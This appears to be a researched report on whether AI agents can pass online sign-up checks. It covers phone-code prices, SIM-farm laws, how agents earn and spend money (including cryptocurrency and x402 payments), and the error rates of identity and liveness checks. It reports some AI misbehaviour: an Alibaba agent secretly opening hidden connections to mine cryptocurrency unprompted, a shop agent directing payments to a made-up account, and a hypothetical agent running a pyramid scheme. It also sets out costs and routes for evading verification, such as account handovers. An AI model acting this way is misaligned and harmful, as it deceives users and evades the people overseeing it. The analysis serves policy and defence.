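Dek attributes much of the gap to virtual numbers. Businesses rent these by the thousand from companies that send and receive messages through software, or from firms that connect devices such as meters and trackers. Each number costs little, but it often carries data identifying its supplier, so a platform can refuse all of that supplier's numbers with a single rule, and many now do.

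A number from an ordinary mobile operator is much harder to refuse than a virtual number, whether it comes on a physical SIM card or an eSIM, a digital SIM built into a phone. It looks like any other customer's number, so to block it a platform would have to refuse all of that operator's numbers and lose real customers as well. Refusing virtual numbers also shuts out some honest users, since some people and small firms use an internet number as their main one.

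When a registration fails, the buyer can lose more than the price of the code. Some platforms block the network address used, and the buyer then has to find another before trying again.

### The cost of a working account

A buyer who pays for every code, including the ones that fail, will on average spend more than the advertised price on each account. If each code costs p, a share s of attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, the buyer needs 1/s attempts per account on average, so the expected cost per account is p/s. This table combines prices from the index with the two success rates from the trial, taking "over 90%" as 90%.

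| Price used | Success rate | Cost per account | Cost of 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average, $0.26 | 21% | $1.24 | $12,400 |
| US average, $0.26 | 90% | $0.29 | $2,900 |
| Japan average, $4.93 | 90% | $5.48 | $54,800 |
| Meta worldwide average, $0.08 | 21% | $0.38 | $3,800 |
| Meta worldwide average, $0.08 | 90% | $0.09 | $890 |

These estimates combine mismatched averages. The US and Japanese prices cover all platforms, the Meta price covers all countries, and the success rates come from two suppliers and one platform. The supplier with the higher success rate probably charges more than the average price, and nobody has published a success rate for Japanese numbers. The table is still useful for showing the approximate cost and how it changes with each input.

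The cheapest code may not be the best value. At these success rates, the supplier with the lower success rate gives cheaper accounts only if it charges less than 23% of the other's price. A platform that learns to recognise a supplier's numbers can therefore raise the cost of an account even if the advertised price doesn't change.

Most of this effect would disappear if the seller charged only for working codes. The buyer would pay 26 cents for the code, plus the other costs of each attempt. At 2014 prices, an email account and a solved CAPTCHA together cost about 0.6 cents. With a 21% success rate, a buyer would need nearly five attempts on average, which would add about 3 cents and bring the total to 29 cents per account, about the same as with the better supplier. Blocked network addresses would increase that total.

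### One account or ten thousand

Whether these sums deter anyone depends on what each account earns. The university cites earlier research, co-authored by Dek, showing that about €10 buys 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or 5 cents each. A seller who paid 29 cents to open a new account for every comment would lose money on each one. Even a 29-cent phone check is therefore useful in this trade, because the seller has to post many comments from the same account to make a profit, and each comment gives the platform another chance to detect the account.

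A phone check does much less against buyers with larger budgets. The university mentions a network of 1,140 automated accounts on X that used generative AI to hold conversations. At X's average price, codes for that many accounts would cost about $130 at a 90% success rate and $540 at 21%. A political campaign or a well-funded fraud operation could easily pay either amount.

A price rise would matter little to an agent that needs only one account for an errand. If the US price rose tenfold, 10,000 accounts at the better success rate would cost $29,000 instead of $2,900, which might end a spam business. A single account would cost $2.90, which an operator who wants the errand done would readily pay, as might an agent with its own money. The debit card that ARC lent to GPT-4 in 2023 held $250, enough for about 45 accounts even at the Japanese price.

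An operator who runs thousands of agents, each with its own account, is again buying in bulk and pays the full cost. The operator can reduce that cost by letting agents share accounts, as the agents in AISI's exercises did without being asked.

A service can also make bulk sign-ups more expensive, without charging people who want only one account, by limiting how many accounts can share a phone number. Maleki and colleagues calculated the cost of 60 accounts at the 2014 prices. If each 42-cent SIM card can be used for five accounts, an attacker needs 12 cards and pays $5.38, including small extra costs per account. With a limit of four accounts per number, the attacker needs 15 cards and pays $1.26 more than that. With a limit of three, the attacker needs 20 cards and pays $3.36 more than the original $5.38. Sharing a card among three accounts saves nothing over buying codes, because either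 way each account costs 14 cents to verify. If SIM cards were as cheap as codes, the service would have to allow only one account per number to get the same result.

Raising the price of a code can have the opposite effect. In the same example, the attacker buys SIM cards instead of codes, so only the person who wants one account pays the increase. A limit on accounts per number avoids this, but it inconveniences people with a good reason to keep several accounts on one phone, such as a family that shares it. The service must also record which accounts used which number.

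The example leaves out honest users, who usually already own a phone and don't need to buy a verification code. This matters for policy because a law that makes SIM cards more expensive raises costs for everyone who buys one, including people who have never opened a fake account.

### Laws on SIM cards and SIM farms

The Cambridge researchers argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage online manipulation. Every fake account that needs a code also needs a number, and reliable numbers need physical cards, which governments can regulate. Codes do cost more in countries where SIM cards cost more. Dek thinks the higher prices probably suppress abuse, which is plausible for the low-margin spam described above. But the index measures prices, not abusive accounts, so it cannot show how much abuse higher prices prevent.

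Registration rules that require buyers to show identification make SIM cards harder to obtain in bulk, but they depend on the shops that activate the cards. India Today NE's *Assam* describes a July 2026 case in which Indian police accused a distributor and a retailer of using forged or unauthorised documents to bypass mandatory identity checks. India's telecoms department had flagged 45 numbers, and police linked several of the cards to fraud. The allegations have not been tested at trial. If they are correct, the cards were registered under the wrong names, and investigators who trusted the register might have suspected the people whose documents the sellers had misused.

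In April 2025 the UK government's *Major step for fraud prevention with landmark ban on SIM farms* announced a ban on possessing or supplying a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The fine will be unlimited in England and Wales and £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again* reported that the ban would cover devices that can manage five or more SIM cards at once. The government was mainly concerned about scam texts, but it also mentioned the use of SIM farms to set up verified accounts in bulk. Respondents to a 2023 consultation agreed that a ban would raise the barrier to entry for criminals, according to the Home Office's *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud*.

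The UK's ban on SIM farms became law on 29 April 2026, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* confirms. The University of Cambridge says the law passed in April 2025, but the ban was only announced then. The government had planned for it to take effect six months after becoming law, which would be 29 October 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers choose when most of its provisions start. In July, a briefing by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, still listed the SIM-farm measures as not yet in force. On 27 July, the Home Office published *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), guidance for police and the public on the offences and on legitimate uses of the devices.

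Other UK rules will probably affect code sellers less. PYMNTS's *Ofcom Announces New Rules to Combat Mobile Messaging Scams* (2026) reports that from 18 January 2027 the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, will require operators to limit how many person-to-person messages a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send. This would barely affect a card that collects sign-up codes, because it mostly receives messages, while a card used for scam texting sends thousands.

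According to the University of Cambridge, a recent Russian law bans people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended codes for Russian numbers. Sellers operating from Russia still offered numbers from other countries. The law therefore helps services that accept only Russian numbers, but does little for services that accept numbers from many countries, because attackers can buy non-Russian numbers instead.

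SIM cards can also cross borders. In January 2026 Malaysia's communications regulator and police seized 50 devices and 5,000 SIM cards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SKMM rampas SIM Box, kad SIM dalam operasi bersepadu* (2026). The regulator said that people often misuse SIM cards in bulk, including foreign ones, to create fake accounts, and it urged operators to tighten registration. Tighter rules in Malaysia would not apply to cards from a country with looser ones. Sellers could similarly avoid the UK ban by running British cards on equipment abroad, although roaming charges and shipping might make codes for British numbers more expensive.

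The privacy and exclusion objections apply mainly to registration. When operators record a name for every number, anyone who can read those records, lawfully or not, can find out who is behind an account. That is a serious risk for a journalist's source or a person hiding from a violent partner. People without accepted documents, including many migrants and homeless people, may be unable to register a SIM card and would then lose access to every service that requires a phone check. Higher prices do most harm to people who can barely afford a phone. A ban on SIM farms avoids most of these problems because few ordinary people own a device that runs five SIM cards at once, and those with a good reason to have one can rely on the exemption.

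None of these laws makes a single code expensive for an agent with money to spend. They could still affect the agent by leaving it no seller to buy from, but that would take enforcement in most of the countries whose numbers a service accepts. Enforcement is far from that broad, since the sellers who gave up Russian numbers carried on selling foreign ones.

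## Judging whether an agent can get and spend money

The agent running on Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone code, although Anthropic was paying for many hours of computing that almost certainly cost far more. The only reason was that nobody had given the agent a means of payment.

A service judging whether a price will stop an agent has to consider whether the agent holds any money, whether it can spend money where it needs to, and whether anyone could trace the payment to a person. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. If an operator lends an agent a debit card, the money stays in the operator's bank account, but the agent can spend it almost anywhere online, and every payment is traceable to the operator. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet may control thousands of dollars and still be unable to pay a shop that takes only cards.

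### Money from the operator

An agent's easiest source of money is its operator, and for ordinary errands it usually needs no other. The operator can lend the agent a card or approve each purchase by hand. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) noted that several payment companies also sell products that let an agent buy things through a customer's existing card or bank account.

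The bank can still refuse or reverse the agent's payment, or block the card. An agent could also take someone else's money, which is theft regardless of what it buys.

### Pay for work

To earn money, an agent must first produce work that is good enough to sell. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures this with 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale Labs, the research arm of a data company. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean cost was $632.60.

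An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three trained evaluators then compare the result with what the professional delivered and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

When Mazeika (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now reports success rates of 15.8% (about 38 of the 240 projects) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the summer, The Decoder and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported a higher top score of 16.1%.

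The researchers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised the drafts. None of the agents had to find a client, open a freelancer's account or collect a payment, and the researchers excluded any project that required direct contact with a client. The agents redid jobs that people had already finished and never worked on Upwork, although *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the index as showing agents completing projects there. An agent looking for real clients on Upwork would also have to pass its sign-up checks and provide somewhere to send the money.

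Newer models have also struggled with real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An agent can still earn money without meeting that standard if some of its work is good enough to sell.

Anthropic tested earning more directly in Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, but the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the model passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

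Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less, approving about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused.

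People supplied the shop's identity and much of its labour. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, ran the experiment with Anthropic. In the first phase, Andon Labs acted as the shop's wholesaler and sent staff to restock it, while customers paid through the payment app Venmo. In the second phase, the agent could create payment links to collect money before it ordered anything, but Anthropic gave it no way to make payments, so that a person would check every purchase. Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human support, and does not say whether its profit figures include the cost of running the models.

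Andon Labs later gave an agent called Luna a much larger budget. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a shop with a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna interviewed and hired staff, but mishandled their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Blooloop reports that Andon Labs, not the agent, signed the lease. According to Fortune (2026), by June 2026 the company was running shops and cafés in this way, with people doing the physical work. These businesses test how well an agent manages money it already has, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent that starts with nothing could acquire any.

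Such an agent is more likely to start with work that needs no premises or staff. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim that his agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. The only evidence is the developer's LinkedIn post. The money came through a publishing platform, which had to pay it into somebody's account.

### Cryptocurrency and self-held wallets

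An agent can receive cryptocurrency without an account at any company. A program creates a self-held wallet by generating a secret key, which is a very large random number, and calculating a public address from it. Anyone can send tokens to the address, but only someone with the key can sign a transfer out of it. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public record of transfers, check that the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient. None of these steps requires a name, so the agent doesn't have to pass a sign-up check.

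None of METR's four agents set up a working Bitcoin wallet in 2023, but the difficulty was in their programming. Companies such as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase now publish toolkits that let an agent manage a wallet.

However, a new wallet is empty until somebody sends it tokens. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths, which was popular on social media. People gave it a wallet containing a "meme token", a cryptocurrency that starts as a joke. The agent promoted the token and, with the help of a speculative craze, increased the value of its holding to more than $1 million. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, typically issuing such tokens.

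Another agent tried to earn cryptocurrency rather than receive it as a gift. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered that an agent they were developing had, without being told to, opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning new tokens by contributing computing power to a blockchain. Marino and Juels mention the case only briefly, but it suggests that an operator who supplies computing power may also be supplying a source of money.

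Agents can also lose money quickly. One agent trying to tip someone $100 sent crypto tokens worth $450,000 instead. An attacker tricked another agent into sending about $100,000. Unlike many mistaken bank payments, blockchain transfers usually can't be reversed.

The holder of a wallet normally needs an exchange to turn tokens into bank money. Regulators often require exchanges to carry out KYC checks, and place similar duties on companies that keep customers' secret keys for them. The bank also identifies the owner of the account that receives the money. An agent cannot pass either check in its own name, so it needs a person or firm to pass them. Marino and Juels point out that some exchanges enforce the rules poorly and some countries have few rules. An agent can avoid the exchange if the seller accepts tokens.

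### Paying for each request

Few sellers want to be paid in a token that may lose a tenth of its value overnight. A stablecoin avoids most of this risk because its issuer pegs it to a currency, usually the US dollar. An agent that holds 50 stablecoins, each pegged to one dollar, should still have about $50 to spend next week.

The x402 protocol is an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. Its name refers to 402, the code with which a web server can reply that payment is required. In outline, a purchase has four steps:

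1. The agent's software requests a page or a piece of data.
2. The server replies with a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the software repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server verifies the payment and sends what the agent requested.

The buyer needs no card, password or account, so the chain of checks that protected the account disappears too. If the service used those checks only to impose a cost, it loses little. At one cent per request, 10,000 requests cost $100, whether they come from one agent or from 10,000. An attacker cannot save money by sharing a resource, such as a phone number, among accounts, because there are no accounts.

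This arrangement works less well for a service that also needs to know who is responsible. The service has a record only of an address, and blocking it achieves little because an agent can create another for free. The payment also gives no evidence that a person is present. The arrangement therefore suits a database that charges for each search much better than a social network, whose users want to know whether they are talking to a person.

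Payment per request also makes a wallet more useful to an agent, because the agent can buy things without first converting its tokens into bank money. Qu and colleagues name two services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and say that some cloud companies now accept it for computing. But a company that accepts tokens may still require an account with a verified phone number, and an email provider that asks for a phone number will not usually accept a small payment instead.

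### When an agent could pay for itself

In an April 2026 paper, Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels of independence. At Level 1 the operator supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment. At Level 2 the agent covers its own costs. At Level 3 it can also start copies of itself on other computers faster than anyone shuts them down, and at Level 4 it can adapt its own methods and code when conditions change.

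An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected income over some period, E[R], at least equals its costs over the same period:

> E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(fees) + C(retries)

Inference costs cover running the language model, and tool costs cover outside services that the agent pays to use. Cloud costs cover rented computers and storage. Fees are the charges for cryptocurrency transfers, and retry costs are the money spent on failed attempts.

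The following example uses invented figures for one week. The agent attempts 20 jobs that each pay $200, and clients accept one in ten.

| Item (assumed) | Calculation | Amount per week |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income | 20 jobs × 10% × $200 | $400 |
| Inference | 20 jobs × $10 | $200 |
| Tools | 20 jobs × $2 | $40 |
| Cloud | One rented server | $30 |
| Fees | Cryptocurrency transfers | $5 |
| Retries | 20 jobs × $5 | $100 |
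| Total cost | | $375 |
| Expected surplus | $400 − $375 | $25 |

This agent barely meets the condition. If a freelance platform kept 10% of its pay, its expected income would fall to $360 and it would lose $15 a week on average. If each job succeeds or fails independently, the agent has a 12% chance of earning nothing in a given week and a 39% chance of completing at most one job, which would not cover its costs. It therefore needs savings to cover bad weeks. It also has to pay for inference before its first client pays, so somebody else must provide the starting money.

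The RLI figures allow a rough check against measured success rates. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, above the mean price of $632.60. Opus 4.8 succeeded about half as often on a third of the budget, so each accepted project would have cost about $600, slightly below the mean. The cheaper model may therefore be closer to supporting itself. Real costs were lower for both models because the researchers set the budgets so that most projects would finish within them. Fable 5 would break even if it spent about $100 per attempted project at the mean price, or about $32 if every job paid the median price of $200.

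These calculations assume that clients would keep hiring a freelancer whose work they reject five times out of six, and that the accepted projects paid as well as the rejected ones. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so their successes were probably not limited to the smallest jobs.

An agent working alone would also struggle to tell which of its work was good enough to sell. When the Center replaced human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that humans accepted. An agent that relied on such a judge would badly overestimate its income.

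Qu and colleagues accept that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite the early RLI score of 2.5%, which has since risen sixfold, so part of their caution is out of date. They reply to sceptics that an agent does not need to be profitable at everything or all the time, that it could find one narrow kind of work that pays, and that its costs are falling. They mention a developer's estimate that its model costs about one dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a full week, which is less than the $200 that the blogging agent supposedly earned. But the two figures describe different systems, and each comes from somebody with a product or a project to promote.

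An agent that covers its costs can still be shut down. At Level 2, it depends on a particular hosting company or on an account that somebody opened by proving their identity. Qu and colleagues call this a choke point because the company can switch the agent off however much money the agent has.

### Risks of cryptocurrency, and the replies

Marino and Juels think that an agent with cryptocurrency could be dangerous whether or not it makes a profit. In their hypothetical example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. It runs the scheme through a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that can hold tokens and pay them out automatically.

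They use this example to explain three risks. The first, which they call autonomy, is that nobody may be able to stop the agent, reverse its transfers or remove the contract, which could keep attracting victims after the agent is gone. The second, anonymity, makes it hard to identify which agent is responsible, or even to tell that it was an agent and not a person. The third, automaticity, is that an agent with no name or reputation could still find suppliers and accomplices. They would not have to trust it, because the contract would pay them once they had met its conditions. This works only when a program can confirm that the conditions have been met, which is easier for a data transfer than for most physical work.

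Marino and Juels also set out the main replies to their argument. Most blockchains are public, so investigators can follow tokens from one address to the next. If an exchange has carried out KYC checks on the owner of any of those addresses, it may be able to name them. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze tokens or refuse to deal with certain addresses, which makes the stablecoins used in x402 payments easier to control than Bitcoin. In rare cases, the people who run a blockchain have agreed to undo transfers. Marino and Juels accept that these controls would lessen the harms, but note that money launderers still use stablecoins.

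The replies are strongest when the sums are large. Investigators will spend months tracing a million dollars, and an issuer will freeze tokens after a major theft. Nobody is likely to do either over a phone code that cost 26 cents, and the agent would have finished signing up before anyone had a reason to look.

Tracing also works better when somebody wants to profit from the agent. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent shares a wallet with its developer or pays the developer part of its surplus. They expect these to appear before fully independent agents because developers gain from them. A developer who wants to spend that income in ordinary shops will probably have to use an exchange, which would make them identifiable. Investigators can't use this method if the agent spends its tokens only on computing and online services.

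Some critics say the risks are not new, since people already use cryptocurrency for fraud. Marino and Juels answer that agents can operate on a much larger scale, and may pursue money as a step towards some other goal without anyone intending it. The Alibaba case gives the second point some support, although a single incident cannot show how common such behaviour is. Marino and Juels recommend limits on what an agent can spend, and wallets that require a person to sign each transfer. Both measures depend on the operator's cooperation, and a service that receives a payment could not see whether either was in place.

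### How much money is enough

An agent needs very little money to pass a phone check. The $200 that the blogging agent reportedly earned in a week would pay for more than 700 codes at the average US price, and so would a single accepted job at the median RLI price. An agent that earns far too little to support itself can therefore still have ample money for one account.

The practical threshold is whether the agent has any money it can spend with the seller it needs. Raising the price of a code from cents to a few dollars stops only agents whose balance falls between those prices. There are probably few of these, because an operator who gives an agent any money is likely to give it more than a few dollars.

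Tokens make the threshold slightly less sharp, because the seller has to accept them and the transfer fee can exceed the price of the code. With an assumed fee of 50 cents, a 26-cent code would cost 76 cents, which almost any agent with a funded wallet could still afford.

A service cannot tell whether an agent has money until the agent tries to pay. The operator decides whether the agent can spend money, and can change this in a minute by adding a card number to the agent's instructions. A service that uses a phone check to keep out single agents therefore depends on unknown operators leaving those agents without money.

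## Judging document checks, face checks and the use of hired people

An agent can pass most phone checks for a few dollars, but it cannot get a passport in its own name or a matching face. To pass a document and face check, it needs either forged evidence or a real person to take the check for it. Better software can catch more forgeries, but it won't stop a willing person with genuine documents.

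### How a service checks identity remotely

Services identify new users over the internet through remote identity proofing. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2026), testimony to Congress by the US government's audit office, describes a three-step process that begins when the applicant enters details such as a name, address and date of birth. The applicant may also photograph a driving licence or passport. The service compares these details with official records to work out which person the applicant claims to be, since thousands of people may share a name such as John Smith.

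Next, the service checks that the document is genuine and current. It looks for alterations in the image and confirms that the identification numbers follow the standard format. At this point the service knows that a particular John Smith exists, but not that he is the applicant. So in the last step the applicant takes a selfie, which software compares with the portrait on the document. The service then sends a code to a phone number. Unlike in an ordinary phone check, it has already validated this number.

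The selfie step often includes a liveness test. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active tests, which ask the applicant to blink or move their head, from passive tests, which examine an image the applicant has already taken.

The law requires only some firms to check their customers' identities. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international anti-money-laundering standards, which governments write into national law. According to FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, the firms covered include financial institutions, virtual-asset service providers (such as cryptocurrency exchanges) and certain other businesses and professions, such as casinos and estate agents. They must perform customer due diligence, which includes the KYC check at sign-up and ongoing monitoring.

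Most email providers, social networks and software registries have no such duty and check identity only if they choose to. An agent that meets a passport check at one email provider can try another that does not require a passport. It gains less by switching banks, because every bank in the country has the same duty.

### What regulators have reported about deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to pass as real. In November 2024, FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, issued an alert about fraudsters using deepfakes against financial institutions. According to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN issues alert on deepfakes targeting financial institutions*, the bureau had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly of fraudulent identity documents. Banks can only report the deepfakes they notice, so these reports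 don't show how many got through. Some of the increase may also have come from staff learning to look for them.

Later warnings cover more but are no more precise. FATF published its scan after discussing the subject at a June 2025 meeting. *FATF Publications*, a notice from Singapore's Ministry of Law to the firms it regulates, warns that deepfakes can defeat customer due diligence and manipulate face checks. NIST's 2025 guidelines added controls for forged media and injection attacks.

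There is firmer evidence that false applicants pass real checks. The General Services Administration runs Login.gov, the shared sign-in service for US government websites. In a May 2025 contract document, the agency wrote that suspected fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's checks at IAL2, the middle level of NIST's scale. Its anti-fraud team investigated all of them, found signs of fraud, and expected the attempts to become much more sophisticated. GAO does not report how many accounts there were or how they passed. Deepfakes may not have been involved, since stolen personal details are also widely available.

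These reports describe fraud by people, some of whom used AI to make the evidence. None describes an AI agent acting alone, but they are relevant because an agent could submit the same files.

### The two error rates

An identity check can accept a fraudulent applicant or reject a genuine one. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for online identity, defines a rate for each error. The false accept rate is the share of checks on fraudulent documents in which the system confirms the document as genuine. The false reject rate is the share of checks on genuine, truthfully presented documents in which the system rejects the document. Liveness tests have equivalent measures under other names.

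Suppose 1% of 100,000 applicants are false, and a check accepts 5% of false applicants and rejects 2% of genuine ones. It would accept 50 of the 1,000 false applicants and reject the other 950, along with 1,980 of the 99,000 genuine applicants. About two-thirds of the people it rejected would be genuine, so a service that treated every rejection as attempted fraud would usually be wrong.

If the service lets applicants try again, more genuine ones will pass, but so will more false ones. If everyone has three attempts and the results are independent, the check turns away about one genuine applicant and admits 143 false ones. In practice the results are not independent, because someone with a broken camera, for example, will probably fail every time. Retries therefore help fewer genuine applicants than in this calculation.

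Vendors can usually make a check accept fewer attacks by letting it reject more genuine users, and vice versa, so one error rate alone is of little use to a buyer. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged documents, describes a fairer comparison, in which researchers set each system to accept 10%, 5% or 1% of attacks and then measure how many genuine users it rejects.

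### What independent tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the most useful public tests, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, on commercial systems it did not name. It set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. The table shows how many systems reached at least the threshold for documents and liveness.

| Step | Systems tested | Accepted few enough fakes | Rejected few enough genuine users |
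|---|---|---|---|
| Document authentication | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 |

Document authentication had the worst results. The fraudulent documents came from a DHS investigations laboratory, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so it was more likely to accept a fraudulent document than a genuine one.

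Only one system met the threshold on both error rates. It may be Microblink's, as the vendor reports accepting 0.88% of fraudulent documents and rejecting 3.15% of genuine ones. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* describes a test of more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states, whereas Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. Either way, the results may not hold for foreign passports.

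With the same 100,000 applicants as before, the DHS results show what a service gives up by choosing one system over another.

| Document check | False accepted | True rejected | False applicants admitted | True applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates from the example | 5% | 2% | 50 | 1,980 |
| Microblink's reported rates | 0.88% | 3.15% | 9 | 3,120 |
| System with the fewest wrongful rejections | 13.8% | 0.6% | 138 | 594 |

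Compared with the most lenient system, Microblink's would keep out about 129 more false applicants and turn away about 2,500 more genuine ones, or roughly 20 for each extra false one kept out. That tradeoff may suit a bank that loses thousands of dollars to each fraudulent account, but probably not a discussion forum. It also depends on the share of applicants who are false. If 10% were false instead of 1%, the stricter system would turn away fewer than two extra genuine applicants for each extra false one it kept out.

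In the liveness tests, most passive systems rarely rejected genuine users but let too many attacks through. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% that DHS allowed.

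These were presentation attacks, in which an impostor shows something to a real camera. The published results include no error rate for injected video, which bypasses the camera. NIST places deepfake video in this second category in its list of threats.

Face matching was more reliable. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met every threshold, although three failed to match more than half of genuine users to their own documents. The test used 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. One vendor reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people.

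But an impostor can choose a document that belongs to someone demographically similar. On the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common between such people as between random pairs, and only seven systems kept them to an acceptable level. Shufti, a vendor that met every DHS goal, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people. That is one in 5,000, twice NIST's general limit of one in 10,000.

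Face checks also reject genuine users more often outside a well-lit test room. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on selfies from 634 paid volunteers. The vendors had set the systems to reject 1% of genuine users, and DHS's benchmark required a rate below 3% on all three phone models. Seven systems met the benchmark in office lighting with staff helping, four met it when volunteers followed on-screen instructions alone, and only one met it in near darkness. One system rejected nobody in the office but 66% of volunteers who used an iPhone in low light.

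From these results, the researchers estimated that a typical system that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in an office would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The study is a good guide to how many customers a service might lose, but it didn't measure how many impostors a system would stop, so a system that accepted everyone would have had a perfect score.

Wrongful rejections also accumulate across the steps. If the document, face and liveness checks each independently reject 2% of genuine applicants, together they reject 5.9%. Protection against fraud does not accumulate in the same way, because only one check may be able to catch a given kind of false applicant. The face match cannot detect a forged document that carries the applicant's own portrait, nor can the document check detect an impostor with a stolen but genuine passport. None of the steps is designed to stop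 a real person who uses their own passport and later gives the account to an agent.

### When a real person hands over the account

A person can pass the check honestly and then lend, rent or sell the account. The service cannot detect this at sign-up because the document is genuine, the face matches and the person is present. Even a check that made no errors would accept them.

The person may not know what they are helping with. NIST's threat list includes attackers who trick a legitimate applicant into completing identity proofing, for example an applicant who thinks they are sending identity evidence to an employer. Such an applicant behaves much like any other, so the service has little to detect.

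Repeated face checks make it harder for an agent to keep using an account that someone else verified. If the service later compares a new selfie with the one from sign-up, an agent that bought the account will fail unless it can reach the seller. An agent that rents the account can still pass, but the person renting it out must be available for each check and may want to be paid again. At an assumed $10 per check, an account that costs $10 to open would cost $130 over a year of monthly checks. Repeated checks can also catch a thief who has taken over an honest user's account.

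A willing person can keep passing these checks for as long as the arrangement suits them, but each new check may wrongly reject honest users. If a monthly check rejected 2% of honest users at random, about 22% of them would fail at least once a year.

The person who lends an account takes on much of the risk. The service's records are in their name, so investigators and creditors will start with them if the account is used to cause harm. Many services forbid customers to transfer an account, and anyone who does so may lose the account and struggle to recover any money in it. Whether they must also repay losses or could face prosecution depends on national law and often on what they knew or should have suspected. The agent cannot share this liability, and the operator may be impossible to find.

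A recorded real name is therefore still useful after a handover, because it gives investigators someone to question. But it can lead the service to blame a person who had little control over what the agent did.

### Whether agents hire people to pass checks

Agents have dealt with hired people in documented cases. GPT-4 messaged a worker about a CAPTCHA in 2023, and Luna recruited staff for its shop. In both cases, the organisation that arranged the experiment supplied the money, and no worker had to lend the agent an identity.

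Much of the recent publicity concerns RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for tasks in the physical world. Agents can find workers and assign jobs through a programming interface, and workers are paid in stablecoins. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site "probably just a gimmick" and described an offer of $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it.

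Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported the site's own early figures of more than 160,000 registered people and 81 agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 people per agent. The site presumably benefits from looking busy, so even the figure of 81 needs independent confirmation.

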